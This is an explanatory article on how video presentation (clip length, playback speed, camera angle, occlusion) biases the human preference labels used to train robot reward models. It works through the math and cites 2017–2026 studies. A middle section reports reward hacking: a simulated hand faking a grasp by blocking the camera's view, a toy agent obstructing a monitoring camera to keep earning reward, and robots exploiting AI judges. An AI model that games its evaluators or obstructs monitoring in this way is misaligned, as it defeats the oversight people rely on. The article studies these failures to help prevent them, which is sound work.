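# How Clip Length, Playback Speed and Camera Angle Bias Human Preference Labels

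## How people label behaviour from video clips

Preference learning from video trains or grades an AI system, often a robot, using people's choices between recordings of its behaviour. A labeller watches two clips and picks the one with the better behaviour, and the recorded choice is called a preference label. From a few hundred labels, a computer can fit a reward model, which scores behaviour that nobody has watched, and can then train the system to raise its score. Engineers use this method when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. For example, most people can tell whether a robot has scrambled an egg well, but it is hard to define "well" as a function of the robot's sensor readings.

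Labellers see the behaviour only on video, and someone has to choose the clip's length, playback speed and camera angle. A presentation effect is a change in judgment caused by these choices while the behaviour itself stays the same. Few experiments have directly measured presentation effects on preference labels, so much of the evidence comes from related settings such as sports refereeing and legal research on video. Where these effects could enter depends on the labelling procedure.

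### The procedure of 2017

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, describes a version of the training loop that is still in use, and much of the later work builds on it. The paper's agents were simple: simulated robots, such as a one-legged hopper, and players of seven Atari video games.

The agent, which is the system in training, starts by behaving more or less at random. At each time step it receives an observation, such as its joint positions or the game screen, and produces an action. Software cuts short segments from the record of this behaviour and pairs them. Three reward models, each fitted to a different random sample of the labels so far, predict which segment a person would choose, and the labeller sees the pairs on which the models disagree most. The researchers who used this selection rule called it crude and found that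 it made the results worse on some tasks.

The labeller sees two clips, each one to two seconds long, a length the team chose partly by timing its labellers. The labeller can answer "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". The software records a left or right answer in the database with full weight on the chosen clip, and a tie with half the weight on each. It discards "can't tell" answers.

Next comes the fitting of the reward model, which rests on one formula:

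$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two segments, and $P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)$ is the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the first. The observation and action at time step $t$ are $o_t$ and $a_t$, and the superscript marks which segment they belong to. The reward model $\hat r$ assigns a number to each pair of observation and action. The sum of these numbers over a segment is the segment's return, and exp is the exponential function. The probability depends only on the difference between the two returns. It is 50 percent if the returns are equal, 73 percent if the first segment's return is one point higher, and 95 percent if it is three points higher.

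This is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from paired comparisons. Chess ratings work on much the same principle. Fitting the model means adjusting $\hat r$ until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Finally, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts an agent by trial and error, trains the agent to collect as much predicted reward as it can. The agent then behaves in new ways, people label clips of the new behaviour, and the cycle repeats. When the team instead gathered labels only at the start of training, one agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up endless volleys.

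Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer each query, and the experiments with human labels needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. On the simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 labels performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward.

The formula has no term for the video. On the robot tasks, the reward model receives numerical data from the simulator, covering 15 to 60 time steps for a 1.5-second clip, while the labeller watches a video rendered from that data. If the camera angle influences a label, the fitting procedure can only attribute that influence to the behaviour.

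The instructions to the contractors, which the paper prints in full, show how the team handled the limits of short clips. The team told them, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." For the hopper, the robot whose centre moves further to the right wins, with height as the tiebreaker. Atari labellers first had to play the game themselves for five minutes, because a short clip often makes little sense to someone who doesn't know the game. They were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, and to treat an agent already dead when the clip starts as average play.

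In the pendulum task, the pendulum sometimes moves off the side of the screen. Contractors were supposed to answer "can't tell" in many such cases, but to prefer a visible pendulum that had not fallen over one they couldn't see. A pendulum that had not fallen could therefore win a comparison just because it was in the frame. This may have been a reasonable guess about which pendulum was doing better, but a wider shot could have shown it to be wrong.

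Christiano and colleagues dealt differently with torque, the turning force in the robot's joints. The standard versions of these tasks penalise large torques, but labellers cannot see torque on a video, so the team removed the penalty from the true reward they used to evaluate their agents. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but a real factory robot can strain its motors even when the strain isn't visible on camera.

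### Comparing clips in 2026

Robotics researchers still collect labels this way, now often with real machines. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), Torne, Mahajan and colleagues at Stanford trained a robot arm to fold shorts, plate toast, lay a table and put a cube in a bowl, using 239 to 325 compared pairs per task. Their labellers watched two recordings side by side and chose a winner on each of several named qualities, such as speed or smoothness, whereas the 2017 labellers gave a single verdict. The researchers then used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the choices into rewards, as before.

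Torne and colleagues show people whole attempts at a task, because two short segments may come from different stages of the task and be hard to compare. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) instead argue in *PAWS* for short segments of fixed length, because people's preferences over long stretches are hard to elicit reliably. Both arguments are plausible.

Some systems now learn from very few human labels. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used five labelled pairs of clips to train a real robot arm to lift a banana, and ten to train it to open a drawer. Their software extended these labels to thousands of unlabelled pairs by using a video model to match similar clips. The arm lifted the banana in five attempts out of ten when trained on the human labels alone, and in eight out of ten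 with the extended labels. But a single label swayed by a bad camera angle would be a fifth of the human labels for the banana task, and the software could spread the error to many other pairs.

Researchers also use clip comparisons to grade robot behaviour without training a reward model. In *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations*, Shi, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested whether robot motions derived from videos of human hands look as good as motions a person steers by remote control. For each of 11 tasks, they took 15 clips of successful runs from each method and paired them at random in three rounds. Ten participants saw the pairs side by side, in random order and without knowing which method was which, and rated their preference on a scale from -100 (strongly prefer the left clip) to 100 (strongly prefer the right). At least six people judged each clip,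 and nobody saw the same clip twice. The motions derived from hand videos won 69.68 percent of the comparisons, or 80.4 percent excluding ties.

*RobotArena ∞* (2025) describes a similar blind comparison in which evaluators also had to write down their reasons. The team found that this made the labels more accurate.

Blinding and random order are good protection against loyalty to a method and against a habit of clicking on the left. They leave untouched four choices that anyone who shows behaviour on video has to make, on purpose or by default:

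- **Length** is how much of the behaviour the clip contains, from a second and a half of a hopping robot to a whole attempt at laying a table.
- **Playback speed** is the speed of the video relative to the event, so that 0.25x is four times slower than real time.
- **Viewpoint** is the position and direction from which the camera sees the event.
- **Occlusion** is the blocking of part of the scene by something between it and the camera, which may well be the robot's own arm.

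In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), a group from Berkeley, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, trained a humanoid robot using one expert's comparisons of 100 pairs of attempts. The expert watched each pair as a synchronised replay from two cameras on the robot's head and one outside it, to see both the fine work of the hands and the motion of the whole body. The group used the expert's choices to select among scores that another AI model had proposed, then trained the reward model on the selected scores. Two rounds of training with that reward model raised the robot's success rate at passing a plate from hand to hand from 53 to 96 percent. The success rates do not show how many of the 100 choices would have changed with a single camera.

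### Random error and presentation effects

Models of preference labelling usually treat labellers' mistakes as noise. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that a labeller answers at random. This replaces the probability $P$ in the formula with $0.9P + 0.05$, which never exceeds 95 percent, even when one clip is clearly better.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses simulated labellers with a wider range of faults than earlier work. The five faults (stochastic, myopic, mistake, skip and equal) together alter 16 or 28 percent of the labels. A myopic labeller gives more weight to the end of a segment. This fault is systematic, but it belongs to the labeller, and none of the five depends on how the clip looks.

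Pooling labels is popular because random error shrinks when more people label the same pair. *R2S-Eval* (2026), a study of automatic grading for robots, had three labellers judge the same 200 pairs of videos in each of two settings and used the majority vote. All three agreed on 78.5 percent of the pairs in one setting and 80 percent in the other. If each labeller makes mistakes independently and equally often on every pair, 78.5 percent agreement corresponds to an individual error rate of about 8 percent, which the majority vote reduces to below 2 percent. In practice the reduction is smaller, because labellers tend to make mistakes on the same hard pairs.

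However, all three labellers watched the same videos. If a gripper blocks the view of a crushed cup, none of them can see it, and their unanimous verdict will look like one of the most trustworthy labels in the set.

A larger sample doesn't help here either. If 70 percent of all possible labellers would choose clip A over clip B at normal speed, but only 50 percent would at quarter speed, a study that collects 100 labels at normal speed will typically find a share within five points of 70. With 10,000 labels, the share will typically be within half a point. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the preference at normal speed, but it doesn't show that the preference would be different at quarter speed.

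The way a clip is presented can interfere with labelling in two ways. It can leave out information, as when the clip ends before the cup tips over or the arm covers the point of contact. A careful labeller can then only guess or answer "can't tell", and an agent can learn to exploit the missing information, as with a robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball. Presentation can also distort judgment when everything relevant is on the screen. One example is the slow-motion intentionality bias, the reported tendency to see an action as more deliberate when the video plays slowly.

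Gaps in the view and false impressions of intent call for different remedies. A second camera may fill a gap, but there is no particular reason to expect it to correct a false impression of intent. A single change can also reduce one problem while worsening the other. Slow motion, for example, may reveal a brief contact that nobody would catch at full speed but also make it look intended.

"Bias" suggests a departure from the right answer, but many preference questions, such as which of two robots folded the shorts more nicely, have no independent right answer. An experimenter can still test whether the display affects labels by randomly assigning labellers to watch the same event at different speeds or from different angles. If the share of labellers giving each verdict differs between groups by more than chance would produce, the display is responsible, because nothing else differed systematically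 between the groups.

Such an experiment measures the size of the effect, but it can't show which display leads to more accurate labels. A changed label is sometimes more accurate, as when a wider shot shows a dropped plate. Showing that a display is misleading requires evidence from outside the video, such as force sensor readings or a count of broken plates.

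## Reported cases of agents that looked right only on camera

The best-known case is a simulated robot hand described in OpenAI's June 2017 post presenting the training method of Christiano and colleagues to the public. *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot was supposed to learn to grasp an object, but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The team added thick white lines to the picture to help labellers judge depth.

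OpenAI's post describes the grasping episode in two sentences and an animation. Three years later, *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) retold it with an animation of the hand hovering near a yellow ball on a platform. Jan Leike and Shane Legg, who had worked on the original method, co-wrote the 2020 piece. It credits the example to the 2017 paper, but grasping is not among that paper's tasks, so OpenAI's post is the primary source.

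### Why labellers approved

A camera turns a three-dimensional scene into a flat picture. If a point lies a distance $X$ to the side of the camera's axis, $Y$ above it and $Z$ in front of the lens, it appears in the picture at

$$(x, y) = \left(\frac{fX}{Z}, \frac{fY}{Z}\right)$$

where $f$ is a constant of the lens. Doubling $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ together changes neither $x$ nor $y$, so every point on a straight line out from the lens lands on the same spot. The hand can stop anywhere along the line between the camera and the ball and still cover the ball on screen.

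A person in the room would notice the gap by using both eyes or moving their head, but neither works on a flat video, so the viewer has to rely on weaker clues such as size and shadow. If the camera is one metre from the ball and the hand stops ten centimetres short, the hand looks 11 percent larger than it would at the ball. That difference is hard to notice in a short clip if you don't know how big the hand is. Overlap doesn't help either, because the hand hides part of the ball whether or not it is holding it.

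The comparison format probably also made labellers more likely to favour the false grasp. They were asked which of two clips was better, not whether either robot had succeeded. Early in training, the other clip may well have shown the hand nowhere near the ball, so even a labeller who suspected a gap could reasonably have preferred the hovering hand. Christiano and colleagues also asked the people labelling Atari games to avoid "can't tell" answers where possible. If the grasping team gave similar instructions, that would have pushed unsure labellers to give a judgement.

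The white lines gave labellers a reference for judging depth. They would not have helped if the hand had hidden the ball completely, because depth markers can't show what the fingers are doing.

### How training strengthened the false grasp

In some clips of the agent's early, random movements, the hand happens to pass in front of the ball. Labellers prefer those clips, the reward model learns to score such positions highly, and the agent returns to them more often. A false grasp is also more likely to happen by chance than a real one, because the hand can be anywhere on the line between the camera and the ball, while a real grasp needs the hand at the right depth with its fingers closed around the ball.

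If labellers later compare a real grasp with a convincing false one, they choose each about half the time, and the reward model learns to give both about the same score. An agent that already uses the false grasp then has no incentive to switch to the real one.

A false grasp doesn't have to look better than a real one to spread. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, studied robots trained on the scores of an AI judge, and they used a standard result about training that penalises an agent for drifting from its initial behaviour. In the simple case where every attempt of the same kind gets the same score, the result is

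$$p_{\text{new}}(c) = \frac{p_0(c)\, e^{r_c/\beta}}{\sum_k p_0(k)\, e^{r_k/\beta}}$$

Here $p_0(c)$ is the share of attempts of kind $c$ before training, $p_{\text{new}}(c)$ is the share afterwards, $r_c$ is the score that kind receives, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum runs over all kinds of attempt. When training changes the agent only slightly, a kind of attempt becomes more common if its score is above the average across all the agent's attempts.

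Suppose 2 percent of a robot's early attempts are real grasps, 10 percent are false grasps and 88 percent are misses, and the judge scores either kind of grasp 0.6 and a miss 0.1. With $\beta = 0.25$, real grasps rise to 8 percent and false grasps to 42 percent. An engineer who tracked only real grasps would see them quadruple and conclude that training was working. The grasping robot's training may not have fitted this formula exactly, but the same thing can happen whenever most of an agent's early attempts score lower than the fake.

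Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new labels throughout training keeps an agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. This works when the labellers can see that the new behaviour is bad. In this case the camera angle fooled the labellers, and new labels from the same angle would tend to repeat the mistake. Krakovna and colleagues are more hopeful that additional feedback can correct such exploits. It could if some of the new clips revealed the failure, for example by showing the hand rise while the ball stayed on the platform.

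Under the explanation above, the agent doesn't need a plan to deceive anyone and only has to repeat whatever raised its score. OpenAI's statement that agents can learn to "trick the evaluators" suggests such a plan, as does Krakovna and colleagues' statement that this agent learned to "fool" a person. When an agent finds an effective but unintended way to earn reward, it is usually called reward hacking. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), reward hacking often consists of optimising the objective exactly as specified.

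*MONA* (2025) gives a toy example in which an agent blocks a camera without any intent to deceive. The agent moves on a grid, earns one point when it pushes a block into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a block going in. If the agent first pushes one of its two blocks in front of the camera, the episode continues and the agent can earn more than one reward. The researchers computed the agent's behaviour with value iteration, which finds the best move in every position. Blocking the camera is the best plan because a second point offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra steps. The grid was designed to produce this behaviour, so it is not evidence that robots find such tricks in ordinary use.

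### Few later cases match

In a close match to the 2017 case, an agent would learn from a judge's scores and get better at earning them without getting better at the task, because of the camera's position or what it missed. Primary reports of this are scarce. Most of the recent candidates use a vision-language model (an AI model that takes in both images and text) instead of a human judge, and each lacks some part of the pattern.

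Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, used two general-purpose automatic judges to train AI models that generate videos of robots at work. They then looked for videos that scored well but failed at the task. In one recurring pattern, blur, shadows or occlusion hid physical defects. In their example, a two-armed robot should move a red can and a silver can to opposite sides of a tray. One judge gave the video 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality.

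The same judge gave that video only 0.35 for how well it matched the written task, so it did not misjudge every aspect of the video. The scores also varied little during training, which makes it hard to tell whether training made occlusion more common. The model generates the whole video, including whatever blocks the view, so there was no physical camera to obstruct.

*Grounded World Model* (2026) reports that the camera's position led a system to choose a wrong action, although the system was not learning from the scores. It renders each candidate action as a particular camera would see it, scores how well the picture matches the instruction, and uses the scores to choose an action. With one camera, it succeeded in 65 of 70 trials. All five failures involved "the yellow object", a banana that looked small and distant from that side and lay in the gripper's shadow. The wrong object scored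 0.002 higher than the banana. When the researchers averaged the scores from this camera and one on the opposite side, the banana scored 0.053 higher.

This is good evidence that viewpoint caused the error, because the system was otherwise the same. It is weaker evidence of exploitation, because the software picked whichever candidate scored highest, and a lead of 0.002 is close to chance. Nobody trained an agent on scores from that camera, though such an agent might have learned to prefer the wrong object.

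*World Action Agent* (2026) describes a mistake with almost the same geometry as the 2017 grasp. A vision-language model controlling a robot judged that both gripper fingers overlapped the side walls of a pudding box. The side view showed the box offset from the fingers, and the gripper closed on nothing. The model detected the empty grasp in the next image, but similar failed attempts used up its remaining turns. In this case the agent misled itself and gained nothing from the error. The model had the side view before it closed the gripper, so a second camera does little to help a judge that misreads the images.

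*RMTL* (2026) plots two episodes of a robot task in which a vision-language model's score was smoother when averaged over several cameras than from any one of them. This hints that scores from a single camera can be erratic, and an agent could exploit a score that changes sharply with camera angle. But averaging also smooths out random error, so the plots don't show how much of the unevenness came from viewpoint.

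Two other studies show agents exploiting visual judges on a larger scale, with no sign that the camera caused the problem. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm on a nut-assembly task using only a vision-language model's judgments. The rewards rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. The model often labeled the task successful too early, sometimes when the arm had only picked the object up. The team made the judgments more accurate by rewriting the model's text instructions using a few demonstrations. They didn't move the camera, so the instructions must have been a large part of the problem.

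The robots in Luo and colleagues' main experiment had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and training also taught them to open the upper one. The drawers were visible to Robometer, the reward model that scored the attempts. It detected that a drawer was opening but was poor at distinguishing the right drawer from the wrong one. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle drawer.

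### What a case report can establish

The grasping case shows that an agent trained on human labels can learn behaviour that only looks right from the labellers' viewpoint. It can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because OpenAI did not report how many grasping agents it trained, how many of them learned this behaviour or how many labels favoured a false grasp. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of agents exploiting badly specified tasks by 2020, but their list doesn't give a rate either, because it leaves out the training runs that went well.

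Published cases could make the problem look bigger than it is, because researchers have more reason to write up a funny failure than an uneventful run. They could also make it look smaller, because a team that only watches through the labellers' camera may not notice a false grasp and so would not report it.

A case report also can't show how much viewpoint matters. The white lines apparently solved the problem, which suggests that poor depth information caused it. But OpenAI didn't publish success rates from before and after the change, or a comparison with an agent that received more labels without the lines.

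In the drawer experiment, the simulated robot initially opened the right drawer in 17.2 percent of attempts and failed by opening the wrong one in 14.1 percent. Luo and colleagues trained five copies of the robot on Robometer's scores and five on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. They then tested every copy on the same 512 starting conditions, using the simulator's data to determine which drawer had opened.

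| Change after training, in percentage points | Right drawer opened | Failed by opening wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Robometer's scores | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Trained on the simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The second group shows that the extra wrong-drawer failures came from the judge rather than from training itself. The effect also appeared on a physical robot. In 120 trials per condition, the robot failed by opening the wrong drawer 24.2 percent of the time after training on Robometer's scores, 10.0 percent after training on the simulator's record, and 8.3 percent with neither.

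To test viewpoint in a similar way, researchers could train several agents on labels of footage from one camera and several on labels of footage from another, then count real grasps using contact data from the simulator. None of the viewpoint cases above includes such a test. Controlled studies that vary only the camera can at least measure how much the labels change.

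## Theory: how a presentation effect reaches the learned reward

Labellers only say which of two clips is better, so a camera angle can make every clip look better without changing any labels. A presentation effect matters for training when it favours one clip over the other, and it does the most damage when it consistently favours the same kind of behaviour.

### When the effect cancels

Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the returns a labeller would perceive in two clips under some neutral display. Suppose the actual display adds $b_1$ to the apparent score of the first clip and $b_2$ to that of the second. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts

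$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R_1+b_1}}{e^{R_1+b_1}+e^{R_2+b_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[(R_1-R_2)+(b_1-b_2)]}}$$

If the display adds the same amount $b$ to both clips, $b_1-b_2$ is zero and drops out of the formula. For example, a lens that makes every robot look 0.9 points more graceful leaves each label as likely as before, so the team trains the same reward model.

Comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the scores, because adding a constant to every Bradley-Terry score changes none of the predictions (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*). For this reason, Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero before training the agent on them.

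The cancellation assumes that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts and that the display adds a fixed amount to the scores. It still holds if some labellers answer at random, because $b$ drops out of $P$ before the random answers are mixed in. But a display can shrink the difference between two clips, as a distant or blurry shot probably does. If a distant camera halves every difference, a clip that is one point better wins 62 percent of comparisons instead of 73. The learned rewards are then half as large, but the ranking of behaviours stays the same. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a fixed spread, which would undo such a uniform shrinkage.

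Losing the constant in the per-step reward can change the best plan. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a task in which an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. If two points are added to every step, the agent gains one point per step instead, and its best plan is to avoid the goal forever. Labels on clips of equal length would be the same under either reward, so an engineer cannot use them to tell which one is right. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by giving every episode the same length. When a robot fell, which would normally have ended the episode, they applied a penalty and let the episode continue.

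### When the effect survives

Suppose two clips are equally good, but the display adds 0.9 points to only one of them. Labellers will choose the favoured clip about 71 percent of the time. If the other clip is 0.9 points better, the display cancels its advantage, and labellers will choose it about half the time instead of 71 percent.

One clip can gain a display advantage over another whenever a team mixes footage from different cameras, or uses software that speeds up longer clips so that every clip lasts the same number of seconds. The harm depends on which clips get the advantage. If chance decides, a clip that is one point better wins 87 percent of comparisons when it has the 0.9-point advantage and 52 percent when its rival does. The labels become noisier, but the better clip still wins 70 percent of comparisons on average, close to the 73 percent it would win without any display effect.

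Assigning presentation at random does not remove the bias when the size of the effect depends on the behaviour. A camera pointing straight at an approaching robot makes its speed hard to judge, which makes slow robots look better than they are even though both clips come from the same camera. The false grasp that OpenAI described in 2017 fits this pattern, because the camera angle made a hand hovering in front of the ball appear to grasp it but had no such effect when the hand was nowhere near the ball.

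If a reward model's input doesn't include playback speed or camera position, the model can only fit any shift they cause in the labels as an effect of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues' reward model for simulated robots had neither input. Their Atari reward model received the game screen four frames at a time, but it also had no record of playback speed.

For example, suppose an engineer slows down every clip in which the robot touches something, so that labellers can see the contact, and suppose slow motion adds 0.9 points to a clip's apparent score. If two clips are equally good but one includes ten steps of harmless contact, labellers choose that one 71 percent of the time. The reward model can reproduce this preference by assigning 0.09 points to each step of contact. An agent that touches something throughout a 1,000-step episode then collects 90 points for contact, even though slow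 motion never added more than 0.9 points to a clip's apparent score.

Testing the reward model on new labels from the same display would not reveal the mistake. If the display adds an amount $b(\sigma)$ that depends only on the behaviour in the clip, the labels still follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with $R(\sigma)+b(\sigma)$ in place of $R(\sigma)$. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when labels have this form, the fit recovers their probabilities exactly, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. The reward model would therefore predict the new labels as well as any model could. The engineer would need labels from a different display to detect the mistake.

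Labels collected under a mixture of displays may not fit any Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues show that training then finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predictions are closest on average to the true label probabilities, weighting each pair by how often people compared it. A display that appears mostly in rarely compared pairs therefore has little influence on the result.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. Its main examples are the labeller's identity and goals, but playback speed and camera position also fit the definition. The paper proves that the learned score ranks each behaviour by its chance of being preferred to another behaviour, averaged over all the others. Voting theory calls this quantity the Borda count.

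The consequences can be surprising. Suppose a robot has three ways of lifting a cup, A, B and C, and labellers see 60 percent of the pairs from the front and 40 percent from the side. From the front they prefer A to B and B to C. From the side they can see A scraping the table, so they prefer B to C and C to A. The chances of winning are then:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
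| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Labelers prefer A to B in most direct comparisons, but the reward model gives B the higher score. That is good if A really scrapes the table, but bad if the side view only makes it look that way. If the team drops C from the data, A gets the higher score.

The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any score to any behaviour, with a penalty on extreme scores. The form used here also requires that the choice of camera is independent of the behaviours being compared. A real data set will meet these conditions only roughly, especially if software chooses the pairs.

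Collecting more labels under the same conditions is unlikely to help. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports on simulated robot tasks in which some features were correlated with the preferred behaviour but were not the reason for the preference. Two standard kinds of reward model improved only slightly as the number of labels rose from 200 to 2,000. The researchers attribute this to the extra labels reinforcing the models' reliance on the misleading features. Slow motion would mislead a reward model in the same way if clips always showed contact in slow motion, although the features in this study were not display effects.

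### Clips of different lengths

Clip length, unlike playback speed and camera angle, appears in the formula for the standard reward model. The model adds up the reward at every step, so a longer clip has more terms in its sum.

Suppose a robot does the same thing throughout two clips, and each step has a reward of 0.1. One clip lasts 20 steps and the other 40, so their returns are 2 and 4, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will choose the longer clip 88 percent of the time. A person who judges the average quality of the behaviour would rate the two clips equally.

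The mismatch distorts training. The formula fits a tie best when the two returns are equal. If each step is worth $r$, a 20-step clip and a 40-step clip have equal returns only if $20r = 40r$, so $r$ must be zero. Enough ties of this kind would push the reward for the behaviour towards zero, however good it is. If comparisons of equal-length clips also showed that people like the behaviour, the fitted reward would be a compromise between zero and the higher value those comparisons support.

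Summing can also favour worse behaviour. Forty steps worth 0.06 each add up to 2.4, while 20 steps worth 0.1 each add up to 2. The formula therefore predicts that 60 percent of people will prefer the longer clip, even though its reward per step is 40 percent lower.

The obvious remedy is to give both clips in a pair the same number of steps, as Christiano and colleagues did within each task. Teams that compare whole attempts at a task can't easily do this, because one robot may lay the table in half the time another takes. They could divide each return by the number of steps, which would make the formula predict a tie in the first example. But this would also remove the faster robot's real advantage, because if every step before the table is ready has a reward of minus one, both robots average minus one per step.

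Labellers can also be told how to combine what happens during a clip into one judgement. For a simulated arm reaching for a target, Christiano and colleagues told them to prefer an arm that stayed at an intermediate distance over one that spent part of the clip near the target and part far away. This instruction fits a penalty that grows with the square of the distance. An arm that spends half the clip at the target and half two units away then has an average penalty of 2, while an arm that stays one unit away has a penalty of 1. With a penalty proportional to distance, the two would tie. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) extends this idea into a remedy that tries to get labellers to follow a chosen preference model.

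### Return or regret

Knox and colleagues think the sum of rewards is the wrong description of what people judge, even when the clips are equally long. They propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the choices in a clip fall short of the best available ones. For a task without chance events, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

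where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward an agent could still collect from situation $s$, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The bracket adds what the agent earned during the clip to what it could still earn afterwards. If the agent made no mistakes, this equals what was available at the start and the regret is zero. The probability of choosing a clip follows the same formula as before, with regret (counted negatively) in place of return.

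In the task where an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, suppose two agents start five steps from the goal and each clip shows two steps. One agent walks towards the goal and the other walks away from it. Both have a return of minus 2, so the summed-return model predicts an even split. The first agent has a regret of zero, while the second has a regret of 4 because it ends seven steps from the goal instead of three. The regret model predicts that 98 percent of people will prefer the first agent, which seems much closer to what people would do.

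This makes the end of the clip important. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one clip ends just before a speeding car crashes into a brick wall, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher return because it hasn't crashed yet, but it also has the higher regret because a crash is now unavoidable. A mistake raises regret when the agent makes it, but lowers return only when the damage occurs. Ending a clip between those two moments therefore changes its return a lot but barely affects its regret.

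Christiano and colleagues told people to judge only what happens in the clip, which means ignoring a crash that would come after it ends. This instruction makes sense if the reward model adds up rewards only over the clip, but it is less clear that people can follow it.

Regret also gives different answers for the clips of 20 and 40 steps:

| What people judge | Share choosing the 40-step clip |
|---|---|
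| Sum of rewards, 0.1 per step | 88% |
| Average reward per step | 50% |
| Regret, if every step is the best available | 50% |
| Regret, if every step falls 0.1 short of the best | 12% |

If people judge by regret, showing them more of a performance makes them rate it lower if it is mediocre but has no effect if it is flawless.

The regret model also makes demanding assumptions. It keeps the Bradley-Terry rule for turning scores into choices and requires labellers to recognise the best available action. In tasks involving chance, it also assumes that people favour good decisions over lucky outcomes, so they would mark down someone who bought a lottery ticket and won. Knox and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, unlimited labels covering every possible pair of clips determine which behaviour is best. They also prove that labels based on summed returns can fail to do so, for instance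 when people make no errors or when episodes can end at different times.

They then compared the two accounts using human labels. Participants learned a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, then compared pairs of three-move clips. In the game, a van receives a negative reward for each move and a large positive reward at its destination. They excluded people who misunderstood the game or who ever preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 of the 143 participants.

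Regret predicted these choices slightly better than summed returns did. The reported losses imply that the regret model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 56 percent (a geometric average), compared with 54 percent for summed returns and 50 percent for guessing. A model that could weight the parts of the regret formula separately reached 58 percent. In that model, the value of the van's final position counted 94 percent as much as the rewards during the clip, and the value of its starting position counted 53 percent as much. The regret formula counts all three equally, and the summed-return formula ignores both positions.

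So these participants cared almost as much about where the clip left the van as about what happened on the way. They had good conditions for judging this, since they could see the whole map and had played the game. Someone watching a robot from a single camera may have a much poorer idea of what will happen next.

Both accounts produced near-optimal agents from the full set of human labels, but the results differed when the team removed pairs in which a clip reached the end of the game before its last move. On a scale where random moves score 0 and perfect play scores 1, the agent trained with summed returns fell to minus 12.7, while the agent trained with regret scored 0.999. The removed pairs had supplied the missing constant because they showed whether an extra move was good or bad.

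Knox and colleagues also varied clip length in simulation. They tested clips of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 20 steps on 30 generated grid tasks, with 3 to 3,000 labels. They used each formula both to generate labels and to learn from them, so the test measures how well a formula works when people follow it perfectly.

Longer clips helped the summed-return model. The rank correlation between clip length and success averaged 0.80 with error-free labels and 0.51 with noisy ones. For the regret model, length had no significant effect with error-free labels and only a small one with noisy labels. The models probably differ because regret already includes the consequences of an action, while the return of a one-step clip includes only the immediate reward. With error-free labels, the two models did about equally well when clips were 20 steps long.

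These simulations may overstate how well long clips work in practice. The simulated labellers judged a 20-step clip as easily as a one-step clip, and the researchers held the number of labels fixed rather than the viewing time.

Return and regret give the same predictions in the special case where two clips start from the same situation, both run to the end of the task, and chance plays no part. This is an argument for comparing whole attempts. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does so, following Knox and colleagues in avoiding labels based on the summed returns of short segments. The researchers acknowledge that this makes it harder to work out which steps led to the preference.

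### Choosing a length on a fixed viewing budget

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) analyses the choice of clip length when the total footage people can watch is fixed. Its method trains an agent directly from comparisons, without a reward model, but the trade-off it describes applies more widely.

Their model of human judgment falls between the return and regret models. A labeller adds up the rewards in the clip, then adds a guess about how much reward the agent will earn afterwards if it keeps behaving the same way. Unlike the regret model, this doesn't require the labeller to know the best possible behaviour. The guess can be wrong by up to $\nu$ points in either direction.

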